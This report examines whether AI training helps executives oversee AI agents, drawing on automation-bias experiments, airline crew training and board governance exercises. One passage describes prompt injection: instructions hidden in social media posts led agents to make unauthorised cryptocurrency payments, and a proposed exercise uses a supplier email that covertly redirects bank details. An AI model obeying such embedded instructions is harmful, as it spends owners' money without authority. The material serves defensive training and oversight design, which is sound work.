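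The London School of Economics' *AI Leadership Skills Executives Should Have in 2026* advises senior leaders not to bother learning to code, and describes the leadership gap as "one of judgement, not technical fluency." When the consultancy Korn Ferry asked heads of recruitment what they were hiring for, critical thinking came first, at 73%, and AI skills came fifth, according to Ivy Exec's *Do Executives Actually Need to Master AI Agents in 2026?* But Korn Ferry's definition of critical thinking includes spotting flaws in an AI system's output and knowing when to override it. Many people would call that an AI skill, so the ranking is weaker evidence against the value of understanding AI than it appears.

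These organisations sell what they recommend. IMD's article advertises its AI programmes, LSE's promotes its AI Leadership Accelerator, and Korn Ferry sells leadership consulting. They also disagree less than their slogans suggest. IMD doesn't ask directors to write software, and LSE wants executives to understand enough to question assumptions. A director who asks for the purchasing agent's error rate on safety-critical parts would satisfy both IMD and LSE.

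Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that a better-informed person will be a reliable overseer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies have little basis in evidence. In the research he reviews, people follow wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and may trust a system more when it provides explanations, even if its recommendation is wrong. He also thinks the job is close to impossible by design, because an organisation adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's errors.

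Green also objects that human oversight gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. His critique therefore applies most directly to the clerk who checks orders and less to the finance director who decides whether the agent should place them. It applies more to executives when they use AI advice themselves.

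### Executives and a share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports the only experiment here with executives as participants, a study of nearly 300 executives and managers. Each looked at a chart of recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately predicted the price a month later, as Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the share with their peers.

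Participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured people, while colleagues raised useful doubts, according to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025).

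The accuracy result is weaker than the sample of 300 might suggest, because all the participants predicted the same price. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The change in optimism and confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the market did. It also fits the finding by Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, that language models tend to extend recent price trends too far, expect returns that are too high, and give ranges that are too narrow. The executives may have picked up these biases.

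The experiment suggests that seniority doesn't stop people from being swayed by a confident answer. It didn't test whether training would help, and predicting a share price is very different from supervising an agent. Discussing AI advice with colleagues before acting on it looks sensible, but a board shouldn't treat the discussion as a safeguard in itself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Green relies on, concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

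### Expert directors and company results

IMD supports its case with a study of 6,000 senior executives, in which 69% said their companies actively used AI and 90% reported no measurable effect on productivity. It interprets these figures, together with a consultancy's finding that few companies gain much value from AI, as evidence of a failure of leadership. Tools that did not yet suit the work, or gains too recent to measure, could produce the same figures. The figures also don't show whether leaders at the successful companies knew more about AI.

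Comparing the profits of companies with and without AI experts on the board would address the question more directly, but the result would still be hard to interpret. An expert may have joined because the company was already doing well. A profitable technology company can attract an expert director more easily than a struggling retailer can, and it has more reason to look for one. Researchers could get better evidence by following companies before and after such a director joined or left for reasons unrelated to the company's performance, and comparing them with similar companies over the same period.

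Profit is also a poor measure of oversight. A board that halts a dangerous agent may lower this year's earnings, and using the untested harness buckle in the car seat example would have raised them slightly. A more useful comparison would be how quickly boards learned of serious failures and what they did next.

### Physicians who had taken a course

A 2025 trial in Pakistan came closer to testing AI training. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations without errors and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

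*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

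The trial suggests that 20 hours of instruction did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also compared good advice with bad advice and had no group without advice. Even a physician who rejected every planted error would have lacked the help that the other group received, so part of the 14-point difference may have nothing to do with over-reliance.

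A second trial tested the effect of adding a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average of judgements from three different language models. Physicians with this help scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

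This is good evidence that changing the display can help people who have already had training. The effect might be smaller in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and there was no particular reason for the rating models to make the same ones. In practice, models can make the same mistakes, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse.

Knowing the subject well seems to help more than knowing about AI, though experts are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

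| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Executives differ from physicians in ways that could increase or reduce over-reliance on AI. A director usually knows much less about a single loan or purchase than a radiologist knows about a mammogram, and so is less likely to recognise a wrong answer. But a director rarely has to decide within minutes and can send someone to check.

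### Warnings compared with practice

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people about failures with letting them experience some. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

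In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group failed to notice in time. The warned group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the other students had learned in training. In a real company, though, that first failure could injure a customer.

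The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern, in which trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. If this holds for executives, practice at catching wrong figures in reports will not prepare them to notice when a report is missing.

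The experiment was small, and its participants were students who watched one system for 100 minutes. An executive might go a year between serious failures, and the researchers did not test whether the effect lasted that long. Still, the experiment is better evidence about training than the physician trials, because it compared two ways of preparing people and measured what they did afterwards.

Reading about AI's limits did less in an experiment with 36 final-year school pupils in Estonia, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). A randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a general introduction. All the pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of the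 puzzles.

The pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few pupils the experiment could just as easily have missed a real benefit. The clearer effect was that those who had read the full text also rejected more of the correct answers, 37% compared with 19%. Overall, they made the right choice about 57% of the time, and the other group about 63%. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

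In two image-classification experiments, Peters and Scharlau found that urging people to distrust an AI system did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* But the evidence on written warnings is mixed. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. In one of them, the text took five minutes to read.

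A longer course with practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on why language models make mistakes. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer, tried it and judged the result. Two days later, all 116 solved science problems with an AI chatbot, using suggested questions that sometimes left out important details. After accepting one of these poor questions, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

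Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. The other pupils had no lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the explanation. Encouragingly, the pupils applied the habit to science even though they had practised on other subjects. We don't know whether a finance director would do the same with a vendor's presentation.

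### Why people who know better still don't check

A director may know that 2% of an agent's decisions are wrong without knowing which ones. Finding the errors takes independent evidence, such as the applicant's file or the supplier's price list, and enough knowledge of the subject to interpret it. This is probably why the very experienced radiologists did better than the others, and why the Estonian pupils were also more suspicious of correct answers.

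Someone can also learn a fact once, but checking takes effort every time. Executives spend much of their day on competing tasks, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that people grow complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. It also finds that simple practice does not overcome this.

Some people check and still go along with the system. Of the students who accepted the false diagnosis on the spacecraft, about 20% had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. They needed to interpret what they saw and be willing to overrule the aid, so more reminders to check would not have helped them. Robodebt's officials had a similar problem on a much larger scale, since several had seen the evidence against averaging.

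Knowledge about AI may even make people more confident in themselves. In a study covered by Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. Self-assessments are therefore a poor way to judge a course. The Estonian pupils felt better informed about how ChatGPT worked after reading the full text. Among the French pupils, answers to a questionnaire about AI did not reliably predict who would question the chatbot.

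Holding people personally responsible may help, but probably not enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people using the model still answered only 16% correctly. Because the model was so bad, the experiment overstates the harm a good one would do, but it suggests that a bonus or a threatened penalty won't make an executive check a model's answers properly.

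### Testing the overseers

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. Second, the public or an elected body must review and approve that justification before the agency can use the algorithm. Afterwards, the agency keeps monitoring how staff respond to the system. Green does not want governments to remove people from decisions or give up algorithms.

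A company's board could refuse to approve an AI agent until someone has tested the people who will supervise it. Suppose a clerk who reviews orders for a purchasing agent is given 1,000 of them, including 50 that the company has deliberately made wrong. The clerk catches 30 of the wrong orders, or about 60% (95% confidence interval roughly 46% to 72%), and also blocks 38 of the 950 good ones, or 4%. The board needs both percentages, because a clerk who blocked everything would catch every error. The clerk would probably catch a smaller share of errors in normal work, where they are rarer and it is easier to stop looking for them.

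The same method can test changes to how people work. Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Directors could write down whether they would expand the agent's authority before they read the agent's recommendation. This would not fully solve the problem, since the executives in the Nvidia experiment had already made a private forecast and ChatGPT still swayed them.

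Green's critique is sometimes hard to reconcile with the laboratory results. He fairly reads the research as showing that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. But cutting missed failures from 80% to 18% would be a very large improvement in most companies. He also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence gives stronger support to his demand that organisations test human oversight before relying on it than to his presumption that oversight will fail.

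His proposal would also give leaders more to learn. They would have to decide whether a test of 50 planted errors is convincing, whether the errors resemble the ones that matter, and whether a 60% catch rate is good enough for loans or harness buckles. These decisions require the judgement that LSE recommends and some of the understanding that IMD recommends, but hardly any programming. Executives would also find it harder to blame the clerk, because they would have approved the arrangement knowing how often it failed.

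### What AI courses leave out about agents

The people in these experiments were shown an answer and could decide whether to accept it. Nama (2026) argues in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that AI literacy courses were designed for that situation, and that agents undermine three of the assumptions behind the courses.

| What the courses assume | What changes with a purchasing agent | What an executive has to decide instead |
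|---|---|---|
| The user sees the output and can judge it | It places thousands of orders that nobody reads | Which orders to sample, and what should trigger an alert |
| The user can reconsider before any harm occurs | It may have paid the supplier already | Which payments to delay or cap |
| The user is the one who acts | It acts with the company's authority | Which permissions to grant, and who can withdraw them |

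Nama describes attackers who hid instructions in public social media posts. People's agents read the posts and made cryptocurrency payments that their owners had not authorised. The owners never received an answer that they could have misjudged. Nama therefore wants training to cover how attackers can manipulate an agent through the material it reads, as well as delegation, oversight and responsibility for harm. Three well-known AI literacy frameworks, including UNESCO's framework for students, do not cover delegation, oversight or responsibility for harm for agents.

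The argument is conceptual, and Nama offers no data on whether teaching these skills would prevent losses. It also applies less to executive education than to schools. Nama says national curricula take five to seven years to change, but a business school can rewrite a short course in a few months. LSE's list of leadership skills already includes human oversight and accountability. But listing a subject is much easier than giving people practice in it. A course could ask executives to choose an agent's permissions and spending cap, then show them a supplier's email with a hidden instruction to change the bank details, and have them work out how much money the agent could have sent before anyone noticed.

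## Flight simulators and airline crew training

In the spacecraft experiment, students who had practised with a faulty aid caught far more missed alarms than students who had only heard a warning. Airlines have trained crews on much the same principle since the mid-1970s, by making something go wrong in a simulator. Software flies an airliner for most of a journey, so pilots, like executives, spend much of their time supervising a system that usually works. But pilots rehearse its failures far more often than executives do, and in a much more accurate simulation.

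### United 173 and crew resource management

Several crashes in the 1970s involved aircraft that their crews could have landed safely. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew was so occupied with a landing gear light that nobody noticed the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people. In 1978, a landing gear problem distracted the crew of United Airlines flight 173 before the aircraft crashed.

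A United Airlines flight was approaching Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978 with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump. The cockpit lights did not confirm that all the wheels had locked. Markers on the wings showed that the main wheels were down, and the airline's manual allowed the captain to land. He chose to circle while the crew rechecked the gear and prepared the passengers for a possible crash landing.

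The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reconstructs the aircraft's fuel supply. The aircraft began circling at about 17:12 with 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for about an hour. At 17:49 it had 5,000 pounds left. The crew could have divided the remaining fuel by the burn rate to work out that the tanks would be empty at about 18:12. The captain instead planned to land at 18:05 with 4,000 pounds, which was impossible. The flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here", but he didn't say when the fuel would run out. The engines failed one after another, and the aircraft crashed at about 18:15, six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

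The NTSB blamed the captain for not watching the fuel, and found that the other two crew members had either failed to grasp the danger or failed to communicate their concern. Apparently nobody had the job of monitoring fuel. The first officer made only subtle comments until an engine failed. The NTSB recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive.

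In 1979 NASA held a workshop on air accidents. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, recounts that research presented there traced most crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, speak up and divide tasks. On flight 173, the captain might have told one pilot to do nothing but fly and watch the fuel, set a deadline for landing, and asked the others directly whether they disagreed with his plan.

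### A simulated flight

The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015) explains how US airlines should run a simulated flight. A full crew takes part, and the regular version lasts at least four hours, including preparation.

A simulator session starts with a briefing, in which the instructor explains the aims and tells the pilots to work as they would on a normal flight. The instructor may also ask how far a junior pilot should press a view that the captain rejects. After the briefing, the instructor is officially absent and speaks only in other roles, such as an air traffic controller or a flight attendant.

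The pilots receive the same kinds of weather reports, fuel figures and maintenance logs as before a real departure, and may have to spot a mistake in them. They set up the cockpit, taxi, take off and climb. The flight runs in real time as far as possible, with radio calls, interruptions and quiet stretches. But many pilots are unusually alert in the simulator because they expect trouble, so they may perform better there than they would on a real flight.

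Suppose part of the electrical system fails. The crew has to work out which instruments still function, who will fly and who will read the checklist, and whether to carry on or land elsewhere. There is often no single correct answer. The instructor gives no hints and doesn't stop the exercise when the crew makes a mistake, so the pilots have to deal with the consequences for the rest of the flight.

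In the debrief, the pilots review the flight first. The instructor asks about their decisions and encourages anyone who has stayed quiet to speak. The instructor can also play short extracts from a recording. The FAA wants airlines to destroy the recording afterwards, which probably makes it easier for pilots to discuss their mistakes.

Pilots do not pass or fail this kind of session, but a pilot who performs poorly must correct the weakness before flying passengers again. Under the scheme described in the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program (AQP)*, airlines also run graded flights, in which an evaluator compares the crew's performance with written criteria. Pilots should not normally meet the same scenario twice.

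### Air France 447

A crew can complete its required training without practicing for the failure it later faces. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice blocked the tubes that measured its speed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, with unreliable speed readings.

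According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigators, the copilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the copilot kept pulling the nose up. His colleague briefly took control, and he took it back without saying so. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

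The stall warning was confusing. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Both copilots of Air France Flight 447 had practised with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* quotes the BEA's view that the "startle effect" helped explain the copilot's excessive control movements, and that the training gap made the problem worse. As in the spacecraft experiment, practice with one failure had not prepared people for a different one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA also wanted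 pilots to practise working together when surprised.

In May 2026 an appeals court in Paris convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447, three years after a lower court had cleared them. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and held that they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including inadequate pilot training. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) expected the legal battle to continue.

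### What crew training has achieved

Researchers often judge training on four levels set out by Donald Kirkpatrick: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether the organisation got better results. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 studies that covered the first three levels. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) also covered accidents in the US Navy.

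| Level | Main finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Average rating of 4 out of 5 in the 2008 analysis | People can enjoy a course and learn little |
| Learning | Medium effect on knowledge and large effect on attitudes | Attitudes can slip back within a few years |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Crews may behave differently when nobody is assessing them |
| Results | No good evidence of an effect on the navy's accident rate | The navy had no untrained group for comparison |

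The best evidence about behaviour comes from observers who sit in on ordinary flights. Helmreich and colleagues report that observed behaviour improves when airlines combine the course with simulated flights and regular refreshers. However, many pilots still ignored advice about automation, such as confirming changes to the flight computer with each other, or flying by hand instead of reprogramming it when they were busy. Attitudes slipped over several years even with refreshers. A small minority of pilots rejected the training altogether, and extra courses did little to change their minds.

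Accident rates are a poor test of crew training because accidents are so rare. Suppose two airlines each make 500,000 flights a year. One has an accident every 2 million flights on average, and the other has trained its crews so well that its risk is half as high. Over ten years, the first would have 2.5 accidents on average and the second 1.25. If accidents happen independently, the safer airline would still have at least as many accidents as the other about 35% of the time. Boards will have the same trouble if they judge leadership training by the number of serious AI failures.

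Hospitals have more outcomes to measure than airlines do. In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) found that the training improved knowledge and behaviour in acute care, but they had too little evidence to judge its effect on patients. In *Saving Lives*, Hughes and colleagues (2016) analysed 129 studies of healthcare team training and found improvements on all four levels of evaluation (reactions, learning, transfer to the job and results). Team training can therefore probably improve results, though hospital staff use what they learn every day and executives may not.

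Evidence on simulations in general is positive but less impressive than their promoters suggest. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) compared games with other teaching for 6,476 trainees. Those who used games scored 14% higher on practical knowledge, 11% higher on factual knowledge and 9% higher on retention. Their confidence rose more than any of these, by 20%, which is a drawback when the training is meant to teach people to doubt a system. Sitzmann also found strong signs that researchers were more likely to publish favourable results. Trainees learned less from games than from other teaching when that teaching was active. A case discussion that forces directors to commit to a decision might therefore work as well as an expensive simulator.

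Debriefs have stronger support. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and estimated that debriefs improve performance by 0.79 standard deviations, enough to put the average person who had a debrief ahead of about 79% of people who had none. These studies mostly measured performance on a similar task soon afterwards, so they can't show what an executive would remember a year later. But a debrief takes little time or money, and a company that runs a three-hour exercise without one is probably wasting much of the exercise.

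### Conditions that executives lack

Flight simulators work partly because engineers can check them against reality. US rules require simulators to qualify before airlines use them and to keep qualifying afterwards, which involves comparing them with data from the real aircraft. When a pilot pulls back too hard, the simulator responds much as the aircraft would. Nobody has equations that predict the reactions of a regulator, a journalist or an angry customer this well. If the facilitator of an executive exercise decides that halting an AI lending agent pleases the regulator, the group may learn only what the facilitator believes.

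Flight simulators in use at the time of Air France 447 were unreliable in a full stall because manufacturers had little flight data to build on. A company running an exercise for executives can also make parts of it accurate and admit that the rest is guesswork. The alerts, the agent's permissions and the steps for switching it off can come from the real system. The regulator's reaction has to be invented, so the facilitator can offer two or three plausible versions to keep the group from mistaking one outcome for proof that it chose well.

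Pilots also practise often. The captain of Air France 447 had simulator training and a check in October 2008 and again in April 2009. The more experienced copilot, who also worked in the airline's operations centre, had flown the outbound leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. A director who serves for six years and attends one exercise a year gets only six rehearsals, probably with a different AI system each time. Short drills on one decision, such as whether to halt an agent, would allow more practice than an annual away day.

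A pilot usually sees within seconds what a movement of the controls has done, whereas executives may wait months to see the effect of a decision. Robodebt ran for years before its leaders stopped it. An exercise can jump from one quarterly report to the next, but then every report seems important and a slow drift becomes easy to see. Including several dull reports would make the exercise more realistic, though participants may complain that nothing is happening.

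Airlines can set clear standards for flying, such as how far an aircraft may stray from its altitude. They find teamwork harder to grade, so they look for specific, observable actions. Companies could do the same without agreeing on the perfect decision. An observer could note whether someone checked who had authority to stop the AI agent, whether the chair asked for objections before deciding, and how long the group took to act after the error rate passed its agreed limit. Grading these actions is fairer than grading the outcome, because a sensible decision can turn out badly.

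The consequences of failing are probably the hardest condition to copy. The Air France captain failed a test flight while qualifying on the A330 in 2007. The airline extended his training, and he passed a month later. Few companies would fail a chief executive on an exercise, especially if the chief executive had hired the trainer. But ordinary simulated flights have no pass mark, and pilots must instead correct any weakness before returning to work. A board could require executives who miss an agreed threshold to repeat the exercise before they approve more authority for an agent. An independent director would need to enforce the rule, because the executives' own staff could hardly do it.

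### Leadership in the cockpit and the boardroom

Airline crew training has always covered leadership and communication as well as flying, so it may teach executives more than the comparison with flight simulators suggests. United Airlines' first course, in 1981, copied a programme that two psychologists had designed for corporate managers. *Crew resource management*, a review of the training, describes how it later spread to anaesthesia, nuclear power and offshore oil. A first officer who doubts the captain and a finance director who doubts the chief executive both have to challenge someone with more power, often before they are sure they are right.

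But the management training that airlines borrowed didn't work especially well in its original form. Pilots complained that it was "charm school", and some early courses used exercises unrelated to flying, such as choosing supplies to survive on the Moon. Helmreich and colleagues found that pilots generally accepted the training more readily once airlines tied it to flying. Courses bought from elsewhere had less effect than those an airline built around its own operations and culture. The problem was worse in countries where junior staff are reluctant to question their superiors, as they are in some boardrooms. These findings come from observing many airlines, not from controlled comparisons, but they are a reason to be wary of a general leadership course with a little AI material added.

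Executives can practise the communication skills without a simulator. A risk manager who tells the board that an agent's error rate is "creeping up" leaves the directors to work out how serious it is, much as the flight engineer on flight 173 left the captain to work out how urgent the fuel shortage was. It would be clearer to say that the rate will pass the agreed limit on Thursday and that the company should halt the agent today. Directors also need to practise questioning vague warnings, as the captain could have done by asking when the fuel would run out.

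## AI governance exercises for boards and executives

Business schools, researchers and governments now run exercises in which directors and executives practise making decisions about AI. They rely on role-play, invented incidents and a facilitator's judgement. The formats range from a three-day course at Cambridge to a one-hour discussion that a company can run itself.

### Rehearsing a boardroom crisis

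Cambridge Judge Business School's *AI Governance for Boards and CXOs* is a three-day course for directors, top executives and senior public officials. The school scheduled a run for 30 November to 2 December 2026, at £5,000 plus VAT. The course has six modules:

| Module | What participants do |
|---|---|
| 1. The governance problem | Study where standard risk frameworks fail for AI, and learn scenario planning |
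| 2. AI futures | Play decision-makers who govern AI development and must trade speed against safety |
| 3. Corporate governance | Work on committee design, directors' rights to information and escalation |
| 4. The OpenAI simulation | Act out the company's board crisis, then redesign its governance |
| 5. Accountability and regulation | Compare EU, UK and US rules, and study the Boeing 737 MAX and other cases |
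| 6. Audit and plan | Complete an audit of AI governance and a 90-day plan, which other participants challenge |

The school says participants don't need deep technical knowledge. That seems fair for the fourth module, because the OpenAI crisis was more about trust, information and power than about engineering.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors had the authority to remove him. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a fast-growing business, and the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) traces much of the company's conflict to that arrangement.

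Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive but soon tried to bring him back, so the board replaced her with an outsider. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced it had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Good Morning America. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Murati's remarks at a Bloomberg conference, reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. OpenAI then reinstated Altman under a reorganised board.

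The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman but acted hastily, without a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting him answer its concerns. It also found that his conduct did not require dismissal. The new board had an interest in that conclusion because it had already taken Altman back. Murati's testimony in 2026 supports the old board's worry about his candour. She said that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

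Acting out the OpenAI crisis lets participants practise checking what a chief executive tells them when most of their information comes through that person, a problem Boeing's directors also had. Participants must also predict how other people will respond to a decision before they vote on it. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could make the dismissal unworkable. Participants can reasonably disagree about whether the board should have given notice, which might have kept Microsoft and the staff on its side or given Altman time to organise against the directors.

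An executive who halts a popular AI agent faces a smaller version of the same problem. If the sales team and customers depend on the agent, they will press for its return within hours, so the executive needs an answer ready.

The simulation has two drawbacks. Most participants know how the real crisis ended, so they may learn only that sacking a popular chief executive is a bad idea. A facilitator could avoid this by changing the facts, for example by dividing the staff or giving the board a document that proves the chief executive misled it. The crisis also involved no malfunctioning AI system, so directors practise challenging a person but not reading error rates. Other schools can use the same events, as Columbia Business School did in a separate teaching case, *What are the areas of concern for OpenAI’s corporate governance structure?*

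People on a course like this also rehearse mostly with strangers. They may speak more frankly than they would in front of their own chief executive, but they can't find out whether their head of operations knows how to switch an agent off. Airlines train whole crews together for this reason. Sending five executives to Cambridge would cost £25,000 plus VAT.

### Playing out an AI race

The second Cambridge module resembles a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, though the business school doesn't name the game it uses. Shahar Avin, of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the game after taking part in a three-person role-play about AI in 2017. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* explains that players play elected leaders and their AI advisers, or chief executives and their teams. A typical game has four teams, such as the US and Chinese governments, OpenAI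 and DeepSeek.

Each round represents two years, and a game usually covers ten to fourteen years in about four hours. The teams decide how to use their powers and resources, including what to research. In the earliest version, they could attempt anything, openly or in secret, and an expert facilitator decided what happened. The designers later wrote rules for deciding outcomes and added random events, which made games more consistent and less dependent on one expert's opinions. The early games typically ran until somebody developed "radically transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society on a large scale and practically irreversibly.

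Ross Gruetzemacher, another of the designers, told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work". The abbreviated version still takes about three hours. He also finds that online players tend to lose interest or answer their email. Busy boards will want a one-hour video call, but the designers tried something similar and were disappointed.

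*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In the games, technology companies generally ended up in a race. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

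Many executives will be tempted to promise more safety than they fund, though few will make decisions about military force. A player who reassures a government in one round, then cuts safety research in the next because a rival has caught up, can see how sensible each step seemed at the time. In the debrief, a facilitator could ask each executive to recall their company's last public assurance about AI and say who has the budget and staff to make it true.

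The game is much less useful for learning to supervise a particular system. An insurer's board, for example, needs to know what share of wrongly refused claims it should tolerate, and a game about rival superpowers deciding whether to release transformative AI does not teach that.

### Exercises for a company's own team

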